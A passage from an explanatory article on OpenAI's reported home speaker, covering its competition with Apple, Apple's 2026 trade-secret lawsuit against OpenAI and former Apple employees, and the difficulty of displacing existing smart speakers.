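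Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, argued that a smartphone is the only device that captures a person's full situation as it changes, including their location. MacRumors reported that in April he described a separate OpenAI phone built around a continuous interface instead of individual apps. If he is right about phones, a speaker alone can't provide what Siri AI gets from an iPhone. His argument also explains why Apple might see OpenAI as a bigger threat than Amazon, which has no phone of its own.

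The dispute over Siri AI in Europe could narrow this gap. If Apple eventually opens the iPhone to competing assistants there, ChatGPT could use a European customer's messages and calendar much as Siri does, which would also benefit an OpenAI speaker.

OpenAI has little experience making hardware, though its staff have plenty. Ive designed the iPhone, and Foxconn, if the report of its involvement is correct, knows how to build devices by the million. Tom's Guide still expected OpenAI to face a "steep climb". Apple has sold home speakers since 2018, and even it had to fix bugs that stopped Siri from working on HomeView.

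Techopedia raised another objection, that buyers may resist a speaker that has a camera and is always listening. OpenAI's problem could be worse than Apple's because people can carry the speaker into a bedroom. Google left the camera out of the Nest Hub for that reason. A physical shutter and a microphone switch would help, but the reports don't mention either.

### Apple's lawsuit

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, four days before Bloomberg described the speaker. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) lists io Products, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan among the defendants. Both men used to work for Apple, where Tan led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch before joining Ive's company.

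Apple alleges that the two men used its confidential information to help OpenAI develop hardware and to learn more from Apple employees who came for job interviews. It also says they taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple. These allegations concern confidential information, not the idea of a companion speaker, although a headline over Quiroz-Gutierrez's article in Fortune called the device a "stolen idea". If Apple wins, OpenAI might have to change a component or a manufacturing method, a smaller setback than abandoning the product.

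In August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction. Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reported that the order would bar OpenAI and the two former employees from obtaining, using or disclosing the disputed information while the case continues. On 13 October, the day Apple unveiled HomeView, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster timetable. He called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

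The hearing the next day also covered OpenAI's request to dismiss the case, according to Deccan Chronicle's preview, *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026). OpenAI agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices and not to use the disputed secrets, Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). It is unclear whether he has since granted it.

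An injunction may change little if it covers only what OpenAI has already agreed to. The copied devices are a greater risk to the release date. If they contain evidence that the speaker already relies on Apple's secrets, OpenAI might have to redesign it months before the planned launch.

OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Apple. It told the court that a former employee took confidential files about an unreleased AI product and gave the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims. Neither company has proved its allegations.

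Apple and OpenAI were recently partners. In December 2024 Apple began letting Siri pass questions it couldn't answer to ChatGPT, if the user agreed. Apple then chose Google's technology for Siri AI, which reduced Siri's need for outside help. People can still use the ChatGPT app on an iPhone, but OpenAI can no longer count on Siri to send it questions. A speaker would let OpenAI reach people at home without going through Siri.

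### Replacing an Echo that still works

OpenAI needs many households that already own a speaker to replace it or add another. If Elizabeth Parks of Parks Associates is right that intelligence will drive the market's next phase more than hardware, OpenAI has a real chance because it is known for its assistant.

Google and Amazon have brought their new AI assistants to many older speakers, which gives owners a reason to keep them. OpenAI has no older speakers to upgrade, so it must sell a new device for over $300 to people whose current speakers may get better AI through a software update.

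The HomePod's history is also discouraging, because Siri's answers improved a great deal during 2018 without raising Apple's market share. ChatGPT is a much bigger improvement, and it can attempt tasks that no speaker could handle in 2018. But most households still use their speakers mainly for music, timers and the weather, which a $100 Echo Dot already handles.
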